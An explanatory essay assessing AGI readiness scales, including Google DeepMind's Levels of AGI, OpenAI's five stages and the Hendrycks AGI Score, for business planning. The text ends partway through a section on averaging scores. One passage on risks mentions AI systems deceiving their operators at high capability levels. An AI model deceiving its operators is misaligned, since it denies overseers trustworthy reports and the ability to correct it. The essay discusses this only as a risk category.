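# Are AGI readiness scales meaningful? Defining and measuring general intelligence for company planning

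## What is an AGI readiness scale, and what would make one meaningful?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental work. An AGI readiness scale, or AGI scale for short, is any scheme that rates how close an AI system is to AGI, either in levels or as a percentage. Laboratories, academic researchers and consultancies have proposed such scales, partly to help companies and governments plan.

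Suppose the directors of an insurance company must decide how many claims handlers to recruit over the next three years, whether to sign a long software contract, and how much risk to accept from automated decisions. Their suppliers tell them that AGI is near, or already here. When OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, 2026, it said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Two weeks later Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. The directors can't work out how many people to hire from claims like these. A scale seems to offer more than a yes or no, because it could show how far AI has progressed and perhaps how fast it is progressing.

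"Readiness" can mean how close the technology is to AGI, or organisational readiness, which is how prepared a company or a society is for AGI. If two insurers buy the same model, and one has put its claims files in order and trained staff to check automated decisions while the other has done neither, the first is much better prepared. A scale that grades the model would still give both the same rating. The laboratories' own scales grade the technology, but the directors' problem is at least as much about how prepared their company is.

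### Where the term came from, and what people mean by it

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. They had to be able to do work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

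The term spread from a suggestion by Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, who didn't know of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) give 2001 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored.

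The term AGI caught on among researchers who felt that their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. It began as a label for a research programme, not as a unit of measurement. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a wholly clear idea of what intelligence is. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, telling Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in people or machines. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, some of which conflict. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly but plan poorly for the long term. If she is right, no single scale can measure progress towards general intelligence.

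Most current definitions of AGI are economic, cognitive or learning-based. The best-known economic definition, from OpenAI's Charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It appeals to planners because it is about work, but Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that it leaves much open about occupations, quality, supervision, cost and time. OpenAI's newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), does not define AGI. It keeps the mission of making AGI benefit humanity, but refers to society having to contend with "each successive level of AI capability".

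Cognitive definitions use the human mind as the standard for general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose comparing AI systems with people on each one. Their approach relates to jobs only indirectly, in that they expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

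The learning-based view rests on a criticism of both. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because its developers can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person must use some general ability to learn to play chess well, but a chess program can play well without one. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it started with and how much experience it needed. His test based on this definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid.

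The three definitions can rate the same product differently. A model that has trained on millions of old insurance claims and now settles new ones better than any employee would be progress on the economic definition, much less on the cognitive one, and close to none on Chollet's, because its skill came from extensive training data. Aguilera Briones compares Chollet's proposal with two other prominent ones, which grade performance or mental abilities, and concludes that they "are three quantities" rather than three estimates of one. Even within a single definition, systems can progress in more than one way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Placing both on one scale requires deciding how much breadth is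 worth how much skill.

### The two schemes that AGI scales copy

The older model is the technology readiness level. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-level version in 1974, and NASA adopted the present nine levels in the 1990s. Each level corresponds to a demonstration. At level 1, scientists have observed and reported the basic principles. Level 4 requires engineers to validate a component in the laboratory, level 6 requires a prototype that works in a relevant environment, and level 9 requires successful missions. For example, knowing that hydrogen and oxygen can combine to make electricity, and having an idea for a machine to do it, is level 1. The fuel cells that powered the space shuttle reached level 9, but a proposed major improvement to them would start again at level 1.

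GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), a manual from the audit office of the US Congress, describes the levels as rising in fidelity, with each step bringing the technology closer to its final form and its surroundings closer to those of actual use. A level therefore applies to a component in a particular setting. Under NASA's rules, if a part rated level 9 on one spacecraft is used in a different configuration or environment, the rating does not carry over.

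The other model is driving automation. The engineering standards body SAE International defines six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Each level sets a division of labour between person and machine. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stands ready to take over. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of traffic jam assist on a freeway. At level 3, the system does all the driving while it is engaged, within limited conditions. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) had already identified the step from level 2 to level 3 as a key distinction.

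A car's automation level depends on the roles its designers intended for the driver and the car. Someone who stops watching the road while using level 1 cruise control is still the driver, though a negligent one. The level therefore doesn't measure how well the car drives, and a clumsy level 4 car ranks above an excellent level 2 car.

AGI scales borrow numbered levels from these schemes, but they have no agreed counterpart to the flight test or to the division of labour between driver and car. Google DeepMind researchers proposed AGI levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" in 2023, but Scientific American noted that they did not specify which tasks an assessor should use, or how many tasks a system must perform to count as general rather than narrow.

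### Some terms from measurement

Operationalising a concept means turning it into a test whose result competent people would agree on. For example, "a strong swimmer" could be defined as someone who swims 400 metres in under eight minutes, which anyone can check with a stopwatch. As Aguilera Briones writes, "A definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed". The Charter's wording could in principle become such a test, but only after someone listed the work, set the quality standard and specified how much human help the system may have.

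Scales also differ in whether their steps are equal. An ordinal scale gives only an order, as places in a race do. The winner may have finished a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. An interval scale has equal steps: going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. NASA's levels are ordinal, and engineers run into trouble when they forget this. For *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015) interviewed staff at seven organisations that use the levels. A manager at BP described a blowout preventer, the safety assembly that seals an oil well, which was rated level 3 because nobody had tested its new outlet valves under the sea. The rating alarmed management, yet a session in a pressure chamber would have moved the valves to level 5 "very quickly, without much effort". Other technologies need years to move up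 the same two levels. A team at John Deere tried to calculate a whole system's readiness from the ratings of its parts, but gave up because, in their words, the maths "didn't work". Similarly, a system at level 3 of 5 is not 60% of the way to AGI unless someone has shown that the steps are equal.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do a fair amount of legal work, because few people can memorise their way through the whole exam without understanding any law. Mitchell objects to giving such exams to AI systems because a good mark may reflect either flexible ability or repeated training data. Chollet designed ARC to avoid this problem, but ARC scores now raise a similar doubt. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that the best systems have come close to the maximum score on the first version of ARC. It asks whether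 these systems have the competence ARC was meant to measure, or whether they can find a rule in one puzzle but cannot reuse it in a closely related one.

A human baseline is the group of people with whom an AI system is compared. The choice of group can determine whether the system counts as "better than a human". A model that translates Japanese contracts into English will do better than almost any adult chosen at random, but may do worse than a professional translator. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI system. That is a sensible baseline for a claim about human minds in general, but the insurance company would want to know how the system compares with its claims handlers.

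Jaggedness, finally, means that AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Suppose a system outscores 99% of people at reasoning but only 21% at remembering what happened last week. A manager who assigned work based on its average of 60 would expect it to be slightly better than a typical person at both, and so would underuse its reasoning and rely too much on its memory.

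### Four tests of a meaningful scale

Independent raters should reach the same level from the same evidence. This is hard even for hardware. A BP executive asked Olechowski and colleagues whether three people working on one project would agree on the readiness level of every piece of equipment. A John Deere manager had noticed that people who favour a technology rate it higher than others do. Raters also disagree partly because words such as "demonstration" are ambiguous. At Bombardier, one reviewer would want a physical test where another would accept a simulation. AGI scales use vaguer words, and their raters often sell the systems they are rating. The scales also have to define what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a model together with its built-in tools, but admit that the intelligence credited to it then depends on the harness, the software around the model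 during the test.

Higher levels must also represent more advanced systems. The order of NASA's levels is easy to defend because a technology that works in space has passed a harder test than one that works on a lab bench. AI systems with jagged abilities are harder to rank. If one model is better at mathematics and another at learning from experience, their ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets, and a different weighting can reverse it. A scale's designers would need to show that systems at a higher level can do nearly everything that systems below them can, and more.

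The level should also predict something that nobody has already measured. There is some evidence that technology readiness levels do this. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US Department of Defense programmes. Those whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget. For the rest, development costs grew by 32% and schedules slipped by 20 months on average. This is only a correlation, and easy projects may both mature early and finish on time. Another study they cite found no significant link between holding a formal readiness assessment and programme performance. Still, the level in the first study helped predict cost and delay. An AGI level that only restates the benchmark scores behind it would add nothing, since the directors could read the scores. It would have to predict something further, such as the share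 of claims the system will settle next year without a person correcting it.

The last test is whether some decision would change with the level. The Department of Defense expects level 4, level 6 and level 7 at three successive milestones, and a programme that falls short needs a waiver. At BP, the equivalent waiver takes 15 signatures. Before a board looks at any AGI scale, it can apply the same test by writing down what it would do at each level. If its recruitment plan, software contract and risk limits would be the same at levels 2 and 3, the board has no use for the difference, however carefully somebody measured it.

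## How do the main level schemes work?

The two best-known level schemes come from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which both build the kind of system the schemes rate. Google DeepMind published its scheme in a research paper with definitions, percentiles and example placements. OpenAI's scheme became public through a news report, with little more than a one-line description of each stage.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

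Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, drew six principles from nine existing definitions and related ideas, including the Turing test and OpenAI's Charter. They wanted to judge a system by what it can do, so a machine could count as AGI without thinking like a person or being conscious. They also wanted to grade breadth and skill separately. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that a model whose code is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough.

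The third principle limits AGI to mental work. A system needs no robot body, but it does need to learn new skills and to know when to ask a person for help. Fourth, a system only has to be capable of the work, so one able to do an accountant's job would qualify even if the law kept every firm from using it. Fifth, tests should consist of tasks that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score than a quiz. The last principle is to define stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint, as the driving automation levels do. Morris and colleagues intended each stage to have its own tests, list of risks and ways for people and AI to work together.

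The result is a grid with rows for levels of performance and two columns, one for narrow systems, which are built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and one for general systems.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do small tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
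| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

The percentiles compare a system with people who have the relevant skill. An Expert system for written English, for example, would write better than nine in ten adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's rating is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues called them "Emerging AGI". They also suggested that developers publish each model's full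 mix of levels, in effect a capability profile, alongside the single rating.

One attraction of the grid is that it can place rival definitions of AGI in different rows. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging and Legg's at Competent. They thought the OpenAI Charter's definition was a better fit for Virtuoso.

"Levels of AGI" places systems in its grid approximately, based on published descriptions and personal use rather than tests, and its human baseline is inconsistent. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the system produces better images than most people can draw. The paper's own rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw, and beating nine in ten illustrators is a much harder test. The paper is also inconsistent about fully self-driving cars, which it places at Superhuman in the main text and "arguably" at Virtuoso in a footnote. A procurement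 manager will have trouble applying these definitions, since even the people who wrote them did.

The word "most" is a bigger problem than the baseline because Morris and colleagues don't fix the share of tasks a system must pass. At one point they say that a system that passes the majority of an eventual test battery at some level can be assumed to have that level. Elsewhere they say that a few tasks that people can typically do, and the system can't, are enough to rule the level out. In a footnote they expect the required share to be very high but probably short of 100%, and leave the figure to future research. Suppose a battery has 100 tasks and a system matches the median skilled adult on 70 of them. The system is Competent under the majority rule but still Emerging under a 90% pass mark, a figure they mention but decline to adopt. Its 30 failures could also be used to disqualify it under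 the stricter rule.

"Levels of AGI" deliberately omits a test battery. It argues that choosing the tasks would be immensely complex and should involve people from many organisations and disciplines. No list could be complete, so it describes a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. Psychological tests designed for people might lack construct validity for computers, and many of the tasks most worth including are open-ended, so somebody has to judge the result. The paper also leaves open whether the people in the comparison should have tools. Comparing a self-driving car with someone driving without any modern safety aids, for example, would tell us little.

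All of that is reasonable for a first paper, but it means the grid is only a plan for a measuring instrument. Burnell and colleagues later called the grid a "first step" and offered their ten faculties as a way to supply the empirical grounding it lacked.

### The separate autonomy levels

Morris and colleagues graded autonomy on its own scale because how much a system can do differs from how much its users let it do. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 1, AI is a tool for routine sub-tasks such as checking grammar. At level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising a set of documents. At level 3, it is a collaborator on an equal footing with the person. At level 4, it is an expert that leads the work while the person guides it or handles parts of it. At level 5, it is an agent that works entirely on its own.

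The autonomy level describes how a model is used. An insurer could use the same model at level 2 to summarise a claims file and at level 5 to settle small claims with nobody checking. A more capable model can be given more autonomy, but that isn't always wise. For example, a company might keep to level 0 when training or examining new staff.

Morris and colleagues also predicted which abilities would make each kind of use workable. They expected that AI would likely be used as a consultant with Emerging AGI, and as a fully autonomous agent with Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence. This is one of the few parts of the scheme that events could contradict. If companies successfully hand whole jobs to agents that nobody would rate above Competent, the AGI level is a poor guide to how much autonomy a system can have.

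### OpenAI's five stages

Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* made OpenAI's five-level scale public in July 2024, after the company presented it at a staff meeting. Level 1 is AI that can hold a conversation. Level 2, "Reasoners", can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Level 3, "Agents", can act on a user's behalf for several days. Level 4 is AI that can come up with innovations, and level 5, "Organizations", is AI that can do the work of an organisation.

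Other accounts word the levels differently, which changes which systems qualify. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) defines agents as "systems that can take actions", with no mention of days, so a program that books a train ticket would qualify even if it finishes in a minute. It defines innovators as "AI that can aid in invention", whereas The Decoder's innovators make inventions themselves. A model that suggests which of ten compounds a chemist should test first would fit only the Fanatical Futurist definition, because it aids an invention without inventing anything.

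OpenAI's executives and other senior leaders drew up the levels and rated the company against them. They planned to adjust the levels after hearing from employees, investors and the board. They told staff that the company was at level 1 and about to reach level 2, and at the same meeting they demonstrated a research project that OpenAI thought showed human-like reasoning. Bloomberg mentions no test that an outsider could have repeated. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that the rating was also convenient, because a company about to reach level 2 is neither behind nor alarmingly far ahead. Goldman also noted that the five levels don't mention AGI, which might arrive at level 4, level 5, or a level 6 that OpenAI had yet to announce.

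A few weeks after the staff meeting, OpenAI posted that the levels were a work in progress and that it would "share more soon". Altman was still referring to them in January 2025. In an interview covered in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said you could find people who would call each of the five levels AGI. He hoped the levels would give "more specific grounding" than the argument over whether AGI had arrived.

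By September 2026 the company's leaders had returned to that argument. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, at which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed everyone to the AGI era. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. The five levels were supposed to replace this kind of question, and Brockman's quoted answers don't mention them.

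The levels do not seem to have governed Astra's release either. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published two days before the launch, attributed the model's extra safeguards to its skill at cybersecurity, which had crossed a threshold in a separate safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leaders still talk about phases and steps. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* describes a note in which Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out goals for a "third phase", but that is a phase of the company rather than a level of AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported on November 30 that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up. It looks as though OpenAI has stopped using the five levels without withdrawing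 them, although a limit on "each step up" would need some scale.

### Are the stages really in order?

OpenAI's five stages look more like five different uses or outcomes of AI than five amounts of one thing. Calling them levels implies that a system at one stage can do everything at the stages below, and that OpenAI knows in what order they will arrive, but there is little reason to believe either. People and organisations often have one of these abilities without the others. A good courier acts independently all day without being able to solve a doctoral student's problems, and a plumbing firm does the work of an organisation without employing an inventor. An AI system might likewise run a delivery business by coordinating many copies of a mediocre worker, which would put it at level 5 without level 4. The basis of comparison also changes from one educated person at level 2 to a group at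 level 5, and groups can do things that no individual can.

AlphaFold is the clearest counterexample. Morris and colleagues say it predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists. That surely aids invention, so AlphaFold would satisfy level 4 of OpenAI's scale, but it would fail level 1 because it can't hold a conversation. A defender could fairly answer that OpenAI meant the levels for general-purpose systems.

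Astra, a general-purpose system, has done the kind of work expected at level 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model helped to solve long-standing open mathematical problems, and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Its standing at level 3 is less clear. OpenAI presents Astra as the best model at operating computers and browsers, but on launch day Axios wrote only that it pushes agents "closer to doing complex professional work on their own", which suggests that goal is still some way off. So a model can help with new mathematics before anyone is sure that it can do ordinary office work unsupervised. Success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second, because a proof can be checked line by line, whereas several days of office work involve changing instructions, missing information and small mistakes that nobody notices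 until later.

Google DeepMind's performance levels avoid this problem, at least in theory. Once raters have fixed the tasks and the pass mark, every Expert system is also Competent, because anything that outperforms 90% of skilled adults also outperforms 50% of them. But the order depends on those choices, and the steps are very unequal. Going from Competent to Expert on a task means overtaking another 40 of every 100 skilled adults, while going from Virtuoso to Superhuman means overtaking the last one, who may be far ahead of the rest.

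Two later proposals enforce the order of levels more strictly. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a system reaches a level only by passing a threshold in every family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. Its score for each family is its worst result on any of that family's test batteries. As long as the thresholds rise from level to level, no system can skip a level. But a system's weakest ability then determines its whole rating. A system that is strong in some abilities and weak in others could share a level with one that is poor at everything, so the level would be no use to a company that wanted the system only for its strengths.

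*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds. Among other things, an "Agentic LLM" must use at least three tools, with a success rate of 60% or more when conditions shift slightly. The next level, "Self-Improving AI", requires at least seven consecutive days of improvement in at least one domain. Two raters could probably agree on whether a system had met these conditions, but probably not on whether it counted as "AI that can aid in invention". The seven-day minimum is still a judgment call, however, and a precise threshold doesn't show that self-improvement belongs directly above tool use.

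### Could the stages be useful anyway?

A defender of OpenAI's stages could argue that they are worth keeping even though they don't measure intelligence. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) compared them to the driving automation levels, which divide up the work without measuring skill. On this reading, the stages list what a customer can hand over to AI: a question, a hard problem, several days of errands, a research project, or a whole business. Each calls for different supervision and a different contract, regardless of the order in which they arrive. TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale* described levels as sensible for any developer, though Altman himself had modest hopes for them.

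Levels might order risks in a similar way. Morris and colleagues expected Expert AGI to bring job losses and economic disruption, but probably less risk of AI carrying out tasks incorrectly. They associated extreme risks, such as systems deceiving their operators, mainly with Virtuoso AGI and superintelligence. On this account, total risk need not rise at every level, but the main concerns would change. Knowing which risks to expect at each level could help a board or a regulator even if the levels measured no single quantity.

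This reply is sound, but it depends on details that OpenAI hasn't supplied. Unlike SAE International's levels, the published descriptions of OpenAI's stages don't set out the duties of person and machine. An insurer that hears its supplier has reached "Agents" doesn't learn who should check the agent's decisions or who pays for a wrong one. With those details, the stages could work as product categories, and it would matter much less whether they were in order.

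### Finer grades of generality

The grid has a different weakness in its columns. A program that plays Go and a car that drives itself both count as narrow, although the car has to recognise objects, plan a route and obey traffic rules. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that nobody can forecast a system's impact without knowing how general it is. They propose five grades, above a zero grade for systems that can't perform a task in any domain:

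- G.1: the system masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer the skill even to closely related ones.
- G.2: it masters a group of related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it works successfully in several domains that need different mental abilities, for example language, logic and creativity.
- G.4: it works successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do every human cognitive task.

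Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade three other properties from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far a system acts without direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are, so a robot in a factory scores higher than the same program in a simulation. Goal complexity is how well a system can break a goal into parts and balance them. They then rated four systems.

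| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

No single ladder could rank all four systems. The Waymo car is ahead of ChatGPT-3.5 on three properties and behind it on generality, so which is "more advanced" depends on what the reader cares about. The generality grades separate AlphaGo from the car, which the grid's narrow column can't do. They are less helpful for the systems most companies are thinking of buying, because ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both graded G.3, although Claude scores higher on everything else. A better general model can only rise above G.3 by covering the "majority" of cognitive domains, and "majority" was already a problem term in Google DeepMind's scheme.

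The grades also reintroduce skill as a criterion. G.2 requires mastery, while the description of G.3 requires only that a system operate successfully. A system can reach G.3 without mastering anything, so a chatbot that is passable at many tasks outranks a self-driving car that drives very well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the four properties still need consistent measures.

### Where does GPT-6 Astra belong?

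Astra is a reasonable test case for these schemes because OpenAI has published a good deal about its capabilities. Besides the mathematics, OpenAI reports that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

The grid is manageable for single subjects. Astra is at least Expert in advanced mathematics, and a rater mainly has to decide whether "skilled adults" means mathematics graduates or research mathematicians. To rate Astra as a general system, the rater has to write the missing list of tasks, find skilled people to compare it with on each one, choose a pass mark, and decide whether learning on the job is compulsory. If the list is mostly technical desk work and the pass mark is a bare majority, Expert AGI is defensible. If the list includes keeping track of a client's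 affairs for months or calming an angry customer, and the pass mark is 90%, a strict rater might leave Astra at Emerging, where ChatGPT was in 2023. Competent AGI is probably the safest rating, but like the original placements, it would be an informed impression. Brockman's belief that OpenAI has reached AGI would imply a much higher rating if he means the Charter's definition, which Morris and colleagues matched to Virtuoso. A rater also needs to know how Astra is being used before assigning it an autonomy level.

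Astra easily meets levels 1 and 2 of OpenAI's own scale. Whether it meets level 3 depends on how the rater defines an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the term has no standard definition, and that people use it both for software that merely calls a tool and for software that pursues a goal over many steps. They quote OpenAI's current definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". This definition doesn't specify a length of time, so Astra meets it far more easily than it meets Bloomberg's "several days" criterion. Astra reaches level 4 if helping with an invention is enough.

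A case can be made even for level 5. Altman told Axios (2026) that with Astra "you can start and run a small business effectively", and compared the model to having "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". A person is still running that business, so the rater has to decide whether AI that staffs an organisation counts as doing the work of an organisation. The rater also has to decide whether level 4 counts while level 3 is in doubt. Depending on these decisions, a careful rater could report anything from level 2 to level 5.

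On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale, the choice is narrower, between G.3 and G.4, because Astra is clearly at G.3 or above and G.5 would require it to do every cognitive task that people can do. The rater needs a list of cognitive domains and a standard for "successfully", and G.4 seems likely on most lists. The other three grades depend on the harness. Astra in a chat window can affect the world only through the person reading its answers, but an insurer that connects it to the payments system gives it much greater efficacy. For this reason, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing agents regularly in each deployment. The insurer would therefore need a profile of its own installation, and a new one whenever it gave Astra another tool.

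## Can general intelligence be given a score?

Anyone who wants to place Astra on Google DeepMind's grid must first write the list of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies such a list, with pass marks and a total. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, whose work on human abilities the paper draws on. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they rate systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%.

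### How the AGI Score works

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists built the theory by giving many tests to many people and using a technique called factor analysis to find tests on which the same people did well. If people who are good at recalling word lists are usually good at recalling stories too, the two tests probably draw on a common memory ability. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow ones, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom, a smaller number of broad ones above them, and general intelligence at the top.

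Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from this theory and made each worth 10% of the total. The table gives each result as a percentage of full marks for that ability.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 60 | 100 |
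| Mathematics | Solve algebra problems from school competitions | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 40 | 40 |
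| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability splits into smaller parts with their own pass marks. Common sense, for example, is worth 2 percentage points of the total. To earn them, a system must score over 85% on a test of everyday physics and over 80% on a test of everyday moral judgement, without searching the web. There is no partial credit. Science is also worth 2 points. A system gets one point for proficiency in physics, chemistry or biology, and both for proficiency in any two. It counts as proficient in physics if it gets the top mark on two Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school pupils take for college credit. Other tasks come only with examples, such as counting the letter t in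 "Tennessee".

The framework is a set of task descriptions rather than a fixed dataset, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. They should also check that a system hasn't memorised the answers, for instance by rewording the questions. This should help the score outlast any one public test, but it gives the grader more to decide. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could arrive at different scores and leave readers to judge whether a grader has been reasonable.

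Aguilera Briones credits the framework with fixing its ten abilities in advance, based on earlier theory, so that nobody can declare a system general by picking the subjects it is good at. But the theory didn't determine how to adapt the tests to machines or how to weight them. Aguilera Briones adds that the definition leaves open whether a system may wait for a prompt before each task. This would matter to an insurer, because a system that handles claims only when prompted is of limited use.

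GPT-5's total is 57%, 30 points above GPT-4's. Ten points of that gain come from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored nothing, seven from reasoning and six from mathematics. Long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed did not improve. Much of the remaining gap is in these three areas, so a score of 57% does not mean that models are a little over halfway to general intelligence and progressing at a steady pace.

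The score also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a later model can't score higher in the subject, even with work like Astra's on open research problems. Hendrycks and colleagues set this limit deliberately, because they want to measure human-level ability and not superhuman peaks. But a company could see a large change in what AI can do for it and no change in the score. By August 2026, their project page had also not added any model released that year and still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

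Hendrycks and colleagues write that the score is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion". They distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. They also say that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. The insurance company's directors therefore can't use the 57% score to work out what share of claims AI could handle or how many jobs it could replace.

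### What happens when ten results become one number

The AGI Score combines results on several abilities into one number. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this number can mislead, because a system could score 90% overall with 0% for long-term memory storage and be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the separate results as well as the total.

The kind of average affects how badly the total misleads. GPT-5's ten results are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean, the sum divided by ten, is 57. Strengths offset weaknesses point for point in this average, so a gain of ten in mathematics cancels a loss of ten in memory. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product, so a single zero makes it zero, and GPT-5 scores the same as a system that can do nothing. The usual remedy is to replace the zero with a small number, called a floor,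 but the score then depends on the floor chosen.

| Kind of average | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 |
| Geometric mean, zero kept | 0 |
| Geometric mean, zero replaced by 0.0001 | about 15 |
| Geometric mean, zero replaced by 1 | about 39 |

Nobody measured either floor. A system that fails all of 50 memory questions might have a true success rate of one in a hundred or one in a million, and the test couldn't show which. Yet choosing one floor over the other changes GPT-5's score by 24 points, nearly as much as the 30-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the original score.

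Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid committing to one average. He argues that an intelligence is general only if it is competent across all the essential abilities, as an engineered system is often only as good as its weakest component. He uses a family of averages called generalised means:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

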